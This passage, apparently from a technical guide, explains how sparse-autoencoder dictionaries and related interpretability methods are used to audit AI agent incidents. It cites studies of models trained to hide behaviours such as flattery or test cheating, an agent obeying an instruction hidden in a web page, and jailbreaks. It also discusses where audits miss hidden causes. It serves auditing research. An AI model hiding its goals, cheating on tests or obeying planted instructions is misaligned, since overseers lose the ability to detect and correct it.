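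A reader of the study suggested that removing the error vectors might damage the model's performance simply by giving later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. This would be more likely if the nonlinear part of the error were responsible. One of the researchers replied that swapping in the error vector from a sentence with the opposite subject moved the model towards the opposite verb. The error vectors must therefore contain information about the particular sentence, although the reader's explanation could still account for some of the damage. The researchers tried to test their own explanation with crosscoders but couldn't train good enough ones, so the dispute remains open.

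### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

Swapping an error vector changes the activation, and almost any change disturbs the model a little. A dispute over SAE errors in GPT-2 small shows that whether the behaviour seems to run through the error depends on what the investigator considers a normal disturbance.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual stream activations in this model with SAE reconstructions, using about 2 million tokens of text. He compared this with replacing each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random points. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

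Gurnee found that the gap wasn't due to reconstructions being too short. It also wasn't due to errors building up over many tokens, since it remained when he replaced a single token's activation. He then compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each. Many were about as harmful as the random points, and others were far worse.

Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) argued that comparing the error with a random vector was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions, including many that hardly affect the output. They proposed instead using the difference between two real activations from other texts, or between two artificial ones with the same average and covariance as real ones, scaled to the length of the error.

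With these comparisons, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly the same for SAEs of various sparsity, but the results varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears, and Lee and Heimersheim write in their abstract that the errors are no longer "pathologically high". Lee and Heimersheim's detailed results support the weaker conclusion that a more realistic comparison explains much of the gap. Their evidence also comes from one small model and relies mainly on average KL values.

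The dispute is about how much errors disturb the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so it doesn't settle whether one particular behaviour depends on them. But it leads to a better control for the swap test. The investigator can take the error vectors of two ordinary sessions at the same kind of token, subtract one from the other and scale the difference to the length of $e' - e$. Adding the result to the incident activation disturbs the model by a realistic amount in an unrelated direction. Suppose the score stays between 2.9 and 4.1 in 200 such runs, while the error swap lowers it to 1.2. The disturbance alone is then unlikely to explain the effect.

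This control is slightly too mild, because a swap also subtracts the original error vector. Lee and Heimersheim found that disturbances that subtract the original activation have larger effects than those that don't, and the same may be true of error vectors. This makes the opposite swap, which inserts the incident's error vector into the matched input, valuable evidence, since damage could easily stop an agent from deleting a directory but is much less likely to make it delete one.

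### Activations the model would never produce

The combination $\hat{x}' + e$ joins features from one text with an error vector from another, so the model would probably never compute it on its own. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with ones assembled from SAE features. Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. These plateaus were less pronounced around the assembled activations, even those designed to match the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. Later layers may therefore respond to mixed activations in unusual ways.

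A simple check is to compare the total probability of the two candidate commands before and after the swap. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the swap has disrupted the model, and the difference between the two commands no longer measures the original choice. It also helps to let the model write a few more sentences and check that they still make sense.

Swapping in the error vector from a second input usually disrupts the model less than setting the vector to zero, because the replacement has a typical length and contains whatever the two inputs have in common. Marks and colleagues set the error vector to zero when there is no second input.

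### Self-repair by later layers

Later layers sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one, which makes the earlier part look less important than it is. Suppose an error vector adds 2.0 to the score of a delete command. When the investigator swaps out the vector, later layers add an extra 1.2. The score falls by only 0.8, so the investigator underestimates the vector's contribution by more than half.

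In the Gemma 2 2B experiments, replacing the error nodes in a narrow band of early or middle layers usually left faithfulness above 0.7, while replacing them in all eight layers from 11 to 18 lowered it to about 0.3. This pattern is consistent with self-repair, which the researchers warn may have hidden part of the effect of the narrower changes. But it could also arise if each layer contributed a little.

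An investigator can swap the error vectors at several neighbouring layers at once and compare the result with the single-layer swaps. A much larger effect means that the single-layer results were too low, whatever the reason. The investigator can also hold the outputs of all later layers at their incident values, which prevents any compensation. This also blocks the normal route through later features, so it measures only the direct effect on the output.

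### The choice of matched input

Swapping the error vectors of two inputs can detect only the effects of information that differs between them. If both vectors contain the information that the user wants to free up disk space, the swap leaves it in place and will not show whether the deletion depended on it.

For an agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page, several matched inputs are reasonable:

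| Matched input | Question that the swap answers |
|---|---|
| The hidden instruction asks for a description of the directory instead of its deletion | Where does the model represent which action the instruction demands? |
| A neutral sentence of the same length replaces the instruction | Where does the model represent that there is an instruction at all? |
| The user explicitly forbids any deletion | Where does the model represent what the user permits? |

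The error vector could account for 70% of the gap in one contrast and 20% in another without contradiction. The investigator should choose the contrast before seeing the results and test several wordings of it, because a single wording may bring in an irrelevant difference. If the shares range from 65% to 75% over ten wordings, the conclusion doesn't depend on the wording. If they range from 10% to 90%, the average means little.

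The gap between the two scores should also be large. With a gap of 0.5, a random change of 0.3 looks like a share of 60%. The Gemma 2 2B study solved this problem by filtering its prompts. An investigator has only one incident and can't filter, so they need a matched input with a clearly different score.

Swapping between inputs of different lengths is also difficult because their tokens don't line up. If the inputs differ early in the transcript, the investigator can swap only at the tokens after the difference, matching them by counting back from the end. But the earlier tokens keep their incident activations, and attention can still carry information about the cause from them to later layers. Rewording the matched input until the lengths agree is usually less work than interpreting the result of a partial swap.

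### Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens

Scoring one token works when an agent is choosing between two commands, but an agent may also mislead its user over several paragraphs or work towards a harmful action in small steps. The investigator then has to find where the behaviour begins, for example by cutting the transcript at several points, generating 20 continuations from each and counting how many become harmful. If the count rises sharply between two cuts, say from 1 to 17, the tokens between them are the best place to test.

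The next step is to apply the swaps to the transcript up to that point and let the model write freely. The new tokens have no counterpart in the matched input, so the swaps don't extend to them, but they still affect the new text because attention reads from the altered transcript. The score is the share of harmful continuations. These invented figures are for 100 continuations in each condition:

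| Swapped part | Harmful continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Features | 48 |
| Error vector | 15 |
| Both | 0 |

The error vector accounts for 47 of the 62 percentage points here and the features for 14. Each count has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so the error vector's effect is clear, but the features' smaller effect could be due to chance. A person or another model also has to judge each continuation, preferably without knowing which condition it came from.

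## What finding no responsible feature shows

Finding no feature for a suspected cause is evidence against that cause only to the extent that the search would have found one if the cause were present. If an investigator suspects that a coding agent deleted a directory to sabotage its user but finds no feature for sabotage, the weight of that result depends on how often the same search finds one when sabotage is the cause.

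### The inference in numbers

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the suspected cause was at work. The success rate $s$ is the probability that the search finds a responsible feature if $H$ is true. The false-find rate $f$ is the probability that it seems to find one if $H$ is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of $H$ after a null result is:

$$P(H \mid \text{null}) = \frac{(1-s)\,P(H)}{(1-s)\,P(H) + (1-f)\,(1-P(H))}$$

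The table starts from a probability of 0.5 and assumes a false-find rate of 0.05:

| Success rate | Probability after a null result | Probability after a find |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.80 |

If a method finds the responsible feature in 80% of the cases where there is one, a null result makes it unlikely that such a feature exists. If it succeeds in only 20% of those cases, a null result barely changes that likelihood, although finding a feature would still be strong evidence. A method can therefore have many published successes and still produce null results that mean little.

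The starting probability matters too. If other evidence has already raised it to 0.9, a null result from a search with an 80% success rate lowers it only to 0.65. The false-find rate is easy to underestimate, because an investigator who reads 500 feature labels looking for anything sinister will probably find something. If the success rate and the false-find rate are both 20%, neither a find nor a null result changes the probability.

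Four independent searches, each with a 20% success rate, would together lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.33. Searches with several dictionaries usually lower it by less because they are rarely independent. Small and large SAEs tend to have high errors on the same tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about attribution graphs. They write that finding no problem in a model would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because their methods could easily have missed the problem. They estimate that their methods give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Using that as the success rate, the probability after a null result would be 0.44, although gaining insight into a prompt isn't the same as finding a hidden cause.

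### Estimating the success rate

An investigator can estimate the success rate by planting a known cause in similar inputs and running the same search. For example, a hidden line in the system prompt could tell the agent to delete any directory named "archive". After checking that the agent obeys, the investigator gives a colleague the features on the later tokens, but not the prompt. The colleague also gets sessions without the hidden line, which provide the false-find rate. If the colleague finds the cause in 6 of 24 planted cases, the estimated success rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 47%. At a false-find rate of 0.05, a null result would then lower the probability that such a cause was present from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.36 and 0.49.

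An instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for a tendency that the model acquired in training. To reproduce such a tendency, the investigator has to train it into a copy of the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained further not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if one guess matched the planted behaviour.

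With only chat access, 35.5% of runs succeeded. One tool added labelled SAE features from layer 50, recorded on 50 generic prompts, but gave little benefit on average. It did help with one model, which had a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. The investigating model identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. The true success rate behind 8 out of 16 could be from about 25% to 75%, so 16 runs give only a rough idea of how much a null result means.

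Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, so an estimate from one kind of planted behaviour may be far off for another. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops more diffusely, which would make the estimate too high. But a dictionary made before that training may represent the altered model badly, as Friedman and Song found after editing single facts, and this would make the estimate too low.

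### How a real cause escapes the search

A search has to succeed at several steps in a row. Suppose the chance is 50% that the dictionary has a feature for the cause at the chosen layer, 60% that this feature appears among those the investigator examines, and 70% that the investigator recognises it. The success rate is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, even though none of the steps looks hopeless. These are the main ways in which a real cause can escape:

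| Where the cause is | What the investigator sees | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| In the error vector | No relevant feature, perhaps with a normal error | The swap test |
| Split over many features | Each feature changes the behaviour only slightly | Turn off the whole group at once |
| In a feature with a misleading label | A relevant feature that looks irrelevant | Read new example texts from the deployed model |
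| At another layer, or in how attention moves information | Nothing unusual at the chosen layer | Repeat the search at several depths and compare attention patterns |
| Absent from the dictionary | Only broader, related features | Run texts in which the concept is certainly present |

The last row overlaps with the first because a concept missing from the dictionary ends up in the error vector. But a concept too weak to pass its feature's threshold also ends up there.

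A cause split over many features is easy to dismiss. Suppose 40 features each add 0.1 to the difference in log-probability between a delete command and a harmless one. Their total of 4.0 makes the agent choose the delete command 98.2% of the time. Turning off any one of them lowers this to 98.0%, but turning off all 40 lowers it to 50%.

An investigator can also miss a relevant feature because it ranks too low. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained three odd objectives into Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They then ranked features by how much more active each was on transcripts that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. On Mistral, the highest-ranked relevant feature came 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. An investigator who had time to check only the top ten features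 would have missed the objective with the SAE but found it with the crosscoder.

For their own method, Wu and Che trained one dictionary on four other models and fitted it to the target model, then trained a second on what the first left unexplained. In the second, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six of their test series, three on each model. They argue that the first dictionary absorbs what the models have in common, such as ordinary wording and template tokens, so the planted objective stands out in the rest. Pushing the model away from the top six directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero.

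The result is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. The transcripts included the model's replies, so a feature for the dessert brand may represent the words of the advertisement instead of the objective behind them. Suppressing the feature would stop the advertisement either way. Wu and Che also note that all three objectives were artificial and that they ran the comparison with other dictionaries only on Mistral.

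Even when a search finds the right feature, the investigator may not recognize its significance. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating model then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating.

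### A missing concept: the refusal direction

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of base and chat models, provides a clear example of a false null result. It examines the refusal direction of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, the counterpart of the one that Galichin and colleagues examined in Gemma 2 2B. As in Gemma, removing this direction makes the model stop refusing, so the researchers knew in advance that the model contained something a good dictionary should represent.

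They trained two SAEs on the model's activations at layer 13 of 24. Both had 32,768 features, a ReLU function and 400 million training tokens in the model's chat template. One was trained on documents from the Pile and the other on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard measures differed only moderately:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance unexplained | Rise in loss after splicing |
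|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 18.8% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 24.6% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 19.2% | 0.280 |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 25.9% | 0.616 |

For the refusal direction, the difference was much larger. Kissane and colleagues calculated the direction from 64 pairs of instructions and approximated it with a growing number of features from each SAE. It took more than 32 features of the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single feature of the conversation SAE.

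The labels would have misled an investigator too. In the conversation SAE, the two features that contributed most to the direction were active on template tokens at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, the top feature was also active on template tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's replies. The next was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. An investigator asking whether the model had recognised a request as harmful would probably have ignored both Pile features.

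Kissane and colleagues also found the feature in each SAE whose direction was closest to the refusal direction, and removed that feature's direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation SAE's feature stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the Pile SAE's feature was less effective. They believe the Pile feature represents mentions of harm in general, because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile and texts about harmful things are common.

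An SAE trained on the base model with conversations also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model. So the training text mattered more than the model version, as it did for reconstruction error. The study is limited to one small model, one older SAE design and a single SAE for each combination of model and training text. But it shows that a dictionary can miss a concept that controls the model's behaviour while its average error is only about six percentage points higher than that of a dictionary that captures the concept.

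### What reconstruction loses: detecting harmful intent

Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the training text. In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this isn't always enough. They tested whether SAE features can identify prompts with harmful intent, even when a jailbreak disguises the request, and compared the features with a linear probe on the whole activation.

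The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts from other sources for the main test. The test prompts included jailbreaks that weren't in the training data and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage in capital letters. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

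No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts properly. About 20 features combined could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the features to do better than the probe on these prompts, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

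To measure how much information the SAE had lost, they also trained linear probes on its reconstructions. On familiar prompts, these scored less than 0.002 below probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. The scores are probably AUROC. If so, on unfamiliar prompts the probe on the original activations misranked about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and the probe on the reconstructions about one in 20. A test on familiar text would have barely detected this loss, and incidents tend to happen on unfamiliar text.

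Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single feature for it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or lack some of their directions. It may also represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. They suspect a mixture. In any of these cases, an investigator who found no feature for harmful intent would be wrong to conclude that the activation contained no information about it.

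However, the probe's success doesn't show that the model used this information. A probe can pick up anything in the activation that correlates with harmful intent, including things that have no effect on the reply. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that features can miss information, but weaker evidence that they miss what caused the model's reply.

### Low error and unfaithful transcoders

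A low reconstruction error doesn't make a null result convincing, because a dictionary can match the model's activations without matching how the model computes them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that although newer SAE designs have improved reconstruction loss, it may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

For cross-layer transcoders, the problem may come from the training objective itself. The toy model with a known mechanism takes four true-or-false inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and has to compute whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this model reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features worked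 like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. An investigator looking for the combining step would find no feature for it, even though the reconstruction error is zero and removing that step from the model destroys its answer.

The training objective rewards this shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. In the usual design, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors joined into one. If a feature writes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 in each, the combined length is √9, or 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 9.

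The researchers who built the toy model also found signs of the shortcut in real language models. In their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they studied how the model completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". Single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed the word to "selling". This also worked on an invented licence, so the features weren't specific to memorised text. They found no such features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested pure memorisation.

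One reader objected that a single layer could solve the toy task, so it may not matter which steps the transcoder represents. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder missed one feature. The researchers agreed that one example isn't enough, but argued that the training objective encourages such omissions.

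A second reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than true and false. A third reader had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 with a penalty that removes the discount for writing to many layers, but the distribution of active features across layers hardly changed. This result casts doubt on the explanation, or at least on the discount being the main cause.

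The toy model proves that a perfect reconstruction can miss a real step, but it has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical for a real language model. The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is harder to judge because nobody knows the true mechanism. The model may have memorised the licence, in which case the single-layer transcoders would be the misleading ones. If an investigator finds no intermediate step with a cross-layer transcoder, they can repeat the search with single-layer transcoders before concluding that the step doesn't exist.

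### Successful searches

Researchers have also used features to find hidden causes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, not only where a bias was relevant. When the researchers suppressed these features, the probability that the model added an unrequested poem about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, advice to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6% of replies, and reminders to vote fell from 56% to zero.

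The search was less complete for a third behaviour, recommending chocolate in any recipe. The bias features contributed, but most of the influence came through other features related to cooking. Lindsey and colleagues also knew what the model had learned. A better test is an exercise in which the auditors don't know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. The available tools included SAEs among others, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

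The value of features therefore depends on what simpler methods can do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives could match SAEs at detecting flawed datasets and accidental correlations, but they don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. They cite earlier work that successfully used features to remove a bias from a classifier and to identify misaligned features in a preference model, but caution that each study examines a single example and that the comparisons vary in rigour.

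Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the mixed record in *Position* by arguing that SAEs may be weaker tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues' experience fits this view. A question-mark feature in their SAE led them to notice that only the harmless prompts in their training data contained questions. They have made SAE research a lower priority but still consider SAEs promising for exploring mysterious failures. Investigators therefore have reason to begin with a broad search through the features. However, a broad search has no defined target, so its success rate is especially hard to estimate, and finding nothing unusual is weak evidence that nothing unusual was there.

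### When a null result carries weight

A null result is most convincing when the investigator already has a feature that reliably detects the suspected cause. Suppose the hypothesis is that the agent believed it was in a test environment, where deleting files does no harm. The investigator collects 60 sessions whose system prompt describes a test environment and 60 similar sessions whose prompt doesn't. If a feature is active before the agent's commands in 57 sessions of the first group and 3 of the second, its success rate is 95% and its false-find rate is 5%. If that feature is inactive before the harmful command, the probability of the hypothesis falls from an initial 0.5 to 0.05.

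This calculation assumes that the belief would look the same in the incident as in the control sessions. If the agent inferred from a file name that it was in a test environment, a feature that responds to explicit descriptions might stay inactive. Some control sessions should therefore contain only indirect hints. The control sessions should also match the incident's template, tools and approximate length, since a feature that works on short prompts may be unreliable late in a long transcript.

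The swap test provides a further check. If swapping the features removes 90% of the gap between the incident input and a matched input, and swapping the error vector removes almost none, the cause at that layer is probably among the active features. Failing to find a sabotage feature is then stronger evidence against sabotage, provided the investigator has tested groups of features as well as single ones. If the error vector accounts for most of the gap, the search covered the wrong part of the activation, and finding nothing should hardly change the investigator's opinion.

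## Improving the dictionary, working without it, and reporting the result

If the harmful output depends on the error vector, the investigator can try a dictionary that explains more of the activation, search the error vector itself, or use methods that need no dictionary. Rerunning the search with another published dictionary takes the least work, while training a new one takes the most and often requires hundreds of millions of tokens, so it is worth trying the other methods first.

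### Choosing another published dictionary

Suites such as Gemma Scope contain several SAEs for the same layer. A wider SAE may have a feature for the missing concept. An SAE with more active features may capture more of the activation, but it gives the investigator a longer list to check.

Each extra dictionary is another chance to find something by accident. If every search has a false-find rate of 5% and the searches are independent, searching ten dictionaries gives about a 40% chance of at least one false find. The investigator should therefore report every dictionary they tried, including those in which they found nothing.

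### Training on similar text

If no published dictionary helps, the investigator can train one on text like the incident's. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this for medicine in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, their SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every level of sparsity.

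The new SAEs' features were also more specific. One was for infectious mononucleosis and another for taste, while the examples from a Gemma Scope SAE included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". A linear function of the activation predicted less of the remaining error, which suggests that the new SAEs had learned features that Gemma Scope lacks. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. However, they measure nonlinear error as a share of the activation's total variance, so the higher values they report would mean that the nonlinear error had grown.

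Training used 49 million of the corpus's about 50 million tokens, so a test on the same corpus would mostly cover text the SAEs were trained on. O'Neill and colleagues also put all the questions into one format so that the SAEs wouldn't need many features for layout. An agent's transcript is full of layout, such as template markers and JSON brackets, so a dictionary for it would need those features. To cover template tokens, the training text should also use the model's own chat template, as FAST does.

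An investigator can instead keep the existing dictionary and add a second one trained on its errors. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call this method SAE Boost. The second SAE reads the same activation as the first, but its training target is the first one's error vector:

$$\hat{e}(x) = W'_{dec}\,\sigma(W'_{enc}\,x + b'_{enc}) \qquad\qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}(x)$$

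The first SAE stays frozen, so its features and their labels remain valid. The second has no constant vector, so it changes the reconstruction only when one of its own features is active. Koriagin and colleagues gave it 1,024 features, with about five active per token, and tested it at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with fine-tuning the whole original SAE on the same specialised text. These are the shares of variance explained:

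| Test text | Original SAE | With a second SAE | Original SAE fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 82.9% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7% to 71.9% | 44.8% to 51.7% |

Fine-tuning gave the best results on the specialised text but made the SAE much worse on everything else. It also raised the number of active features on general text from 50 to between 66 and 95. An agent's transcript mixes several kinds of text, so an SAE fine-tuned only on tool outputs might reconstruct a directory listing well and the user's instructions badly.

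The second SAE can also make reconstruction of general text worse if its training is too short. With fewer than 100 million tokens, it lowered the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly formed features became active where they didn't belong. The loss became negligible only after about 200 million tokens, and the results in the table come from a billion tokens per domain. At 10,000 tokens per session, 200 million tokens is 20,000 sessions, more than many investigators will have. The continued training that repaired a base model's SAE in 2024 took only 5 million tokens, but the problem there was a small group of extreme tokens.

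The new features appear meaningful. The second SAE for chemistry had a feature for oxygen in chemical contexts, while the original SAE's features with the most similar directions were for numerical thresholds and people's names. A language model given a feature's label also predicted whether the feature was active more accurately for the second SAE than for the first (average scores of 0.75 and 0.67). However, Koriagin and colleagues tested the two SAEs on different texts, and chemistry features may be easier to label. They didn't test agent transcripts or jailbreaks.

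More active features bring little further improvement. Raising the number per token in the second SAE from 5 to 50 increased the total on the United Nations debates from 61 to 106, but the variance explained rose only from 77.4% to 79.8%. Another option is to train a longer series of SAEs. In the version described in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each SAE receives only what the previous one left unexplained, so they have to run one after another.

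The features in the turn-level SAEs of Der and colleagues describe a whole turn instead of a single token. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest token-level features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-level feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the turn-level features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74% of the time using them, compared with 95% using token-level features. Turn-level features are therefore better for identifying what kind of thing went wrong than for finding the decisive token.

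### Keeping the incident out of the training data

The incident transcript should not be in the dictionary's training data. Otherwise, the dictionary may learn a feature for a file name that occurs only in that transcript. Such a feature would look like a discovery because it is active in the incident and nowhere else.

The investigator should train on other sessions from the same system and set aside some ordinary sessions for testing. The split has to be by session, since neighbouring tokens from one session are too similar to serve as a test. In this made-up comparison, the figures are mean normalized errors:

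| Text | Original dictionary | Extra training on 20,000 other sessions | Extra training on the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary sessions set aside for testing | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The dictionary trained on the incident has the lowest error on the incident text, but nothing it learned carries over to other sessions. The other dictionary reduces error by about a third on both kinds of text, so its new features probably represent something general.

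The training data can include sessions with similar misbehaviour, because a dictionary can't learn a feature without examples. The investigator should hold a few of these sessions back and check whether the new feature is active in them. The investigator should also recompute the percentile and repeat the swap test for any new dictionary. If the error vector still accounts for 70% of the gap between the incident and a matched input, the extra training hasn't captured the cause.

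### Searching the error vector

The investigator already has the error vector of every token, so searching these vectors takes little extra compute. One approach is to use SAEs for other parts of the model, because a concept missing from the SAE for a layer's residual stream may have a feature in an SAE for one of the outputs added to that stream, such as the layer's MLP output. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of such SAEs, and each could explain between 6% and 10% of it. This leaves most of the error unexplained, but the method requires no new dictionary.

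The investigator can also look for other tokens with a similar error vector. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature with a strength of 3 on the incident token, and the squared length of the error vector is 25. If another token has the same missing feature and its error is otherwise unrelated, the cosine similarity of the two error vectors is 9/25, or 0.36. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Error vectors share some structure, though, so the investigator should first subtract their average, then compare the similarities with those of ordinary tokens. If the 20 most similar tokens all come from lines about expired backups, the missing concept is probably related to expired backups. Clustering the error vectors of the whole transcript can reveal such groups without a starting token.

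A third approach looks for a direction that separates inputs that cause the behaviour from matched inputs that don't. The simplest choice is the difference between the average error vectors of $n$ inputs of each kind:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e'_i$$

To test whether $v$ matters, the investigator swaps only the part of the error vector that lies along $v$. If the full error swap lowers the score by 2.8 and this partial swap lowers it by 2.1, $v$ accounts for about 75% of the effect. The investigator can then label $v$ the way they would label a feature, by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

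A direction that separates the examples used to find it proves nothing by itself. With 40 inputs of each kind, there are 80 vectors in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Unless the vectors are linearly dependent, some direction will separate the two groups perfectly, even if the investigator assigns the inputs to groups at random. The direction therefore has to separate new inputs that weren't used to find it, preferably with different wording.

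Finally, the investigator can train an SAE on the errors alone. Engels and colleagues trained one on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part, using about 100 million tokens for each. Labels for features from the linear part predicted activity about 5 percentage points more accurately than labels for features from the nonlinear part. So if most of the incident's error is nonlinear, this approach is less likely to produce a useful label.

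### Methods that use the whole activation

Methods that work on the whole activation aren't affected by what a dictionary leaves out, but they explain less. A linear probe needs examples labelled with a suspected cause, so it can confirm a suspicion but not suggest one. It can also detect information that the model doesn't use, which is the main reservation about Smith and colleagues' nearly perfect probe for harmful intent.

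The difference of means can also be applied to whole activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a direction of this kind for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents its situation as a test. The researchers subtracted the average activation on neutral descriptions from the average on descriptions that called the situation a test. They found the result "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with another method, so they used transcripts that both methods flagged as examples.

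In a separate experiment, the researchers suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring, which moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. For comparison, they suppressed directions made from sentence pairs that had nothing to do with testing or monitoring, such as one sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These had smaller effects or none. An investigator can use the same control, because any difference between two sets of prompts gives a direction, and strong steering in almost any direction changes the output.

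Patching replaces the whole activation at one layer and token with the activation from a matched input, as the swap test does when it changes both parts. Repeating this over layers and tokens shows where the decisive information is. For example, the information may matter at the directory listing up to layer 12 and at the last token from layer 18 onwards, which would mean that attention moved it between those layers. Patching can't show what the information is, so the investigator has to infer that from the difference between the two inputs.

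Some newer methods describe an activation in words. Anthropic trained a language model, called an activation verbalizer, to summarize the meaning of the activation on one token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a version of this method as a response to the complexity of the output of SAEs and attribution graphs. A second model reconstructs the activation from the summary, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The method therefore has its own reconstruction error, which an investigator would need to measure on the incident input. The verbalizer can also make up details, so Anthropic treats a concept as well supported only if it appears consistently in the summaries, especially across several tokens.

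Behavioural tests don't require access to activations. To study destructive actions, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the action and had the model continue from that point many times. The model was less likely to do damage when it reasoned about the step first. Simple searches of the training data for key phrases or commands also helped explain some bad habits that the researchers had struggled to trace to particular internal representations. An investigator can similarly delete one line from a tool output and count how often the agent still deletes the directory. If the count falls from 62 to 3 in 100 runs, the line was a major cause, regardless of what the dictionary missed.

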